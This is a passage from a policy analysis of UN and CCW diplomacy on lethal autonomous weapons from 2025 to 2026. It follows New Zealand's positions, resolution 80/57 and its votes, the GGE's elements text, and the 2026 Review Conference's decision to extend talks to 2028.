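Participants disagreed about what complementarity allowed. Australia spoke for 21 states, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and said that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". The group saw the consultations as a chance to inform other countries about the GGE and invite them to join the CCW, according to *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). Five of the 21 had abstained on the resolution in the plenary, and none had voted against it. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea also objected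 to a parallel process.

Acheson found that most participants regarded the meeting as a complement to the GGE, and that many delegations complained about the GGE's slow progress. Amnesty International wanted the Assembly to go further and open negotiations the following year. Both sides could cite the resolution, which protected the GGE's mandate but also let states raise subjects the group had neglected.

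New Zealand did not join the 21 states, although Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom are among its closest security partners. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists a New Zealand delegate as speaking once, on 12 May, in the discussion after the GGE chair's briefing. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs posted no New Zealand statement, so the record does not show what the delegate said.

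New Zealand does not appear among the speakers on any other topic, including law, which took up the longest part of its 2024 submission. Austria spoke in that first discussion and on all six later topics. Ireland spoke on five of the six, and Kiribati, a much smaller Pacific state that had also sponsored the resolution from the start, spoke on three.

The meeting produced published statements and a list of subjects that a treaty might cover, but the participants negotiated no text and took no decisions. The sponsors still had to decide what to ask the Assembly to do that autumn, when autonomous weapons would again be on its agenda.

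## The 2025 and 2026 resolutions and the decision in Geneva

For the autumn of 2025, New Zealand and the other sponsors chose to write a resolution supporting the GGE, whose mandate ran until 2026, rather than ask the General Assembly to hold a second meeting in New York or open treaty negotiations.

### Why the sponsors looked to Geneva

A second meeting would have let states continue discussing human rights and policing, which the GGE had little room for. But several governments had objected in May to any parallel process, and Russia thought the consultations had achieved nothing. Its delegate told the First Committee on 6 November that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

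Russia made this complaint while opposing a different draft, a proposal by the Netherlands and South Korea for three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. The committee approved the paragraph on those exchanges by 148 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. A year earlier, 19 states had abstained on the paragraph convening the New York consultations. A proposal for another New York meeting on autonomous weapons would therefore probably have passed, but with more abstentions than the Geneva exchanges received. States could discuss some of the same problems at those exchanges.

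The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline was the main argument for opening treaty negotiations in the Assembly. However, many of the governments that wanted negotiations had just said they would hold them in Geneva. On 5 September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". They wanted to start from the rolling text, a draft of elements for an instrument, which the group's Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Austria and New Zealand among the 42. Proposing negotiations in New York a few weeks later would have contradicted that offer.

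The Geneva route also had support from governments that did not support the New York route. In May, France and Germany joined Australia's statement against a process outside the GGE, and in September both joined Brazil's statement.

### What resolution 80/57 asks for

Austria, New Zealand and 19 other states submitted draft L.41 on 14 October 2025. It became resolution 80/57. The draft, published by the United Nations, has four operative paragraphs:

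- Paragraph 1 underlines the need for a "comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach" and encourages states to hold further exchanges.
- Paragraph 2 stresses the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the objectives and purpose of the CCW, and to bring more states into that treaty.
- Paragraph 3 calls on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations".
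- Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The draft does not convene a meeting or request a report. It mentions negotiations as a goal, but sets no date and does not specify whether the result should be binding. Paragraph 3 is addressed to the parties to the CCW, so it most naturally refers to negotiations in Geneva.

In the preamble, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and, in the same sentence, his remark that the CCW work "is moving in the right direction". Both supporters of a treaty and defenders of the GGE could cite that sentence. The preamble also describes the rolling text as "a significant milestone".

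In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots said it was "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what the campaign saw as the majority's wish to launch negotiations urgently. It also regretted that the sponsors had not asked for more consultations and had left the form and purpose of the "further exchanges" open.

The committee adopted the draft on 6 November and the plenary on 1 December, with these votes for, against and abstaining:

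| Part of the draft | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135–3–14 | 140–3–14 |
| Preamble: recalls the 2024 report and the 2025 consultations | 137–1–15 | 141–1–15 |
| Paragraph 1: encourages further exchanges | 142–0–10 | 147–0–10 |
| Paragraph 3: completes the elements with a view to negotiations | 135–5–13 | 138–5–14 |
| Paragraph 4: puts the subject on the next agenda | 140–4–8 | 145–4–8 |
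| Whole draft | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

The United States, Iran and Russia asked for these votes, but a state can ask for a vote without voting no. The UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows how each country voted in the committee.

The 2025 draft was milder but did not win more votes than the 2024 draft, which had received 161 in the committee. Fewer states abstained in 2025, but the number opposed rose from three to five in the committee, and to six in the plenary. Lower attendance may explain part of the fall in support, because eight fewer states took part in the committee's vote than in 2024. As many states voted against paragraph 3 as against the whole draft, even though the paragraph left negotiations to a forum where every opponent that belonged to the CCW would have a veto.

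New Zealand was one of the 21 states that submitted the draft, and it remained a sponsor after ten more joined, including Colombia, Ecuador and Vanuatu. That brought the total to 31, slightly more than in 2024.

### New Zealand's wording since 2022

New Zealand spoke about autonomous weapons twice in the First Committee in October 2025 and did not call for binding rules either time. The table compares both speeches with its earlier speeches to the committee.

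| Speech | Key phrase | What else it said on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | "new, legally binding rules and limits" | Asked the parties to the CCW to deliver them |
| October 2023 | "pleased to be a main sponsor" | Argued that all UN members should consider the risks |
| October 2024 | "pleased to be a main sponsor" | Repeated the argument for involving all UN members |
| 14 October 2025 | "urgent action" | Congratulated Austria on convening a group of countries |
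| 23 October 2025 | "effective multilateral rules and limits" | Called New Zealand a main sponsor and praised the GGE's work |

The 2025 phrase keeps "rules and limits" from 2022 and replaces "new, legally binding" with "effective multilateral". Either a treaty or a voluntary code that enough states accepted would fit the new wording.

Lack of time explains some of the change. On 14 October, Ambassador Deborah Geels had eight minutes to cover all of disarmament, from nuclear weapons to cyber security. On 23 October, Kate de Boer had three minutes and spent most of them on landmines and cluster munitions, because five European states had recently withdrawn from treaties banning those weapons. Her speech, as published by MFAT, has two sentences on autonomous weapons. She was also adding national remarks to a joint statement on conventional weapons that Canada, Australia and New Zealand (CANZ)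 had already presented.

But "legally binding" would have added only two words, and in the same debate Geels urged all states to join the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, according to the text published by MFAT. Brazil's joint statement in September also asked only for "an instrument". New Zealand therefore put its name to three statements on autonomous weapons in two months, none of which specified that the rules should be binding.

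Even so, the evidence for a change of policy is weak. The government reconfirmed the 2021 Cabinet decision in January 2024 and announced no revision after that. New Zealand had also left out the call for binding rules in October 2023, when that decision was in force. Brazil's statement praised the rolling text for following the example of the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding on the states that join them. New Zealand most likely still wanted a treaty but had stopped pressing in public for the feature that divided states most. As a result, a delegate who heard only its 2025 speeches could not have told whether it wanted a treaty or a declaration.

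New Zealand went further on negotiations than its closest partners. It joined Brazil's statement, which Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States did not, and continued to sponsor the resolution in New York. It therefore supported the same next step in both forums.

### From 42 states to a majority of the parties

The GGE's mandate, agreed in 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so governments that disagreed about this could work on the same text.

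Delegates had made some progress by September 2025. They were still arguing about how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The 42 states acknowledged that the text was unfinished but considered it good enough to begin negotiations. They expected to settle most remaining differences before the mandate ended, and the rest during the negotiations.

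Support then grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a running tally by a group that monitors states' positions, counts 46 supporting states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the GGE's March 2026 session, where the African Group made a statement in favour of a legally binding instrument. In September 2026 Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries, four of them new to the count, which brought the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

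New Zealand is among the 76 because it joined in September 2025 and the count is cumulative, so its inclusion does not show that it endorsed Brazil's update a year later. Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument, although the same group counted 130 states that had done so at some point.

New Zealand did not stand out in the detailed negotiations. Automated Decision Research counted how often delegations spoke at the March 2026 session, and New Zealand is not among the countries it lists as speaking at least five times. Austria spoke at least ten times and Ireland at least five. The count covers only statements in formal meetings, so it leaves out written proposals and work done in private.

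A majority was not enough, partly because any party could block the text, and governments that opposed a treaty or had not made up their minds had a large part in shaping it. Of the 26 most active countries in March, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia and the United States each spoke at least ten times.

### The text of September 2026 and the October vote

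The GGE held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A week before it began, the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC appealed jointly to governments, arguing that the group's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations.

On Saturday 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries, the whole membership of the CCW, had agreed a text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Arab News, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was not yet public, but campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for stalling.

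The agreement was important because Russia and the United States had to accept it too. But accepting a set of elements did not commit anyone to negotiate on them. It is also uncertain whether all 76 supporters of negotiations were satisfied with the final version, since the versions they had endorsed dated from between May 2025 and the opening of the last session. The African Group was careful to praise the text as it stood at the start of that week.

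The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running in October 2026, a few weeks before the parties to the CCW were due to decide what to do with the text. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states voted in favour. Over the four years, support in the committee ranged from 156 votes in 2025 to 164 in 2023. The total does not show whether New Zealand sponsored the resolution again.

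### The Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The GGE's mandate was ending, so they had to agree on a new one for the work to continue. If supporters of a treaty held out for a mandate to negotiate binding rules, one objection could leave the CCW with no mandate on autonomous weapons.

Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Because decisions required consensus, the dispute delayed the conference before it had discussed any question about weapons.

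Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. New Zealand's 2021 policy would place it among them, but the total alone does not show that its delegation spoke in favour of such an instrument at the conference.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to continue the talks for two more years, without deciding whether the rules due by 2028 would be binding. Many countries had supported a new treaty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News.

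The agreement can be called progress because the work did not lapse, as it could have when the mandate ran out. The experts can start from a text that every party has accepted, which they could not do in 2023. They have a date to work towards, and the large military powers are still taking part. Since the parties did not rule out binding rules, governments that want them can still argue for them until 2028.

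Activists blamed the military powers, particularly Russia and the United States, for the weak result. They argue that it was a failure because the parties had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and already had a text that 76 states considered a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Secretary-General had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, and the parties ended that year without even agreeing to negotiate one. AFP noted in September that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Two more years of talks also give the opponents another chance to block the result in 2028.

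The critics are right about the main decision. The new date is useful, but the parties postponed deciding whether to begin negotiating a treaty, which they had to settle. The majority that wanted a treaty could not overrule the rest in Geneva. It might have been able to in New York, because 98 states are just over half of the UN's members. But some of the 98 might not vote to move the talks out of the CCW, and the Assembly might require a two-thirds majority. Stop Killer Robots had proposed in 2025 that states begin negotiating at once "with all those who are willing to do so". Such a treaty could be stronger and quicker to agree, though Russia and the United States would probably not join.
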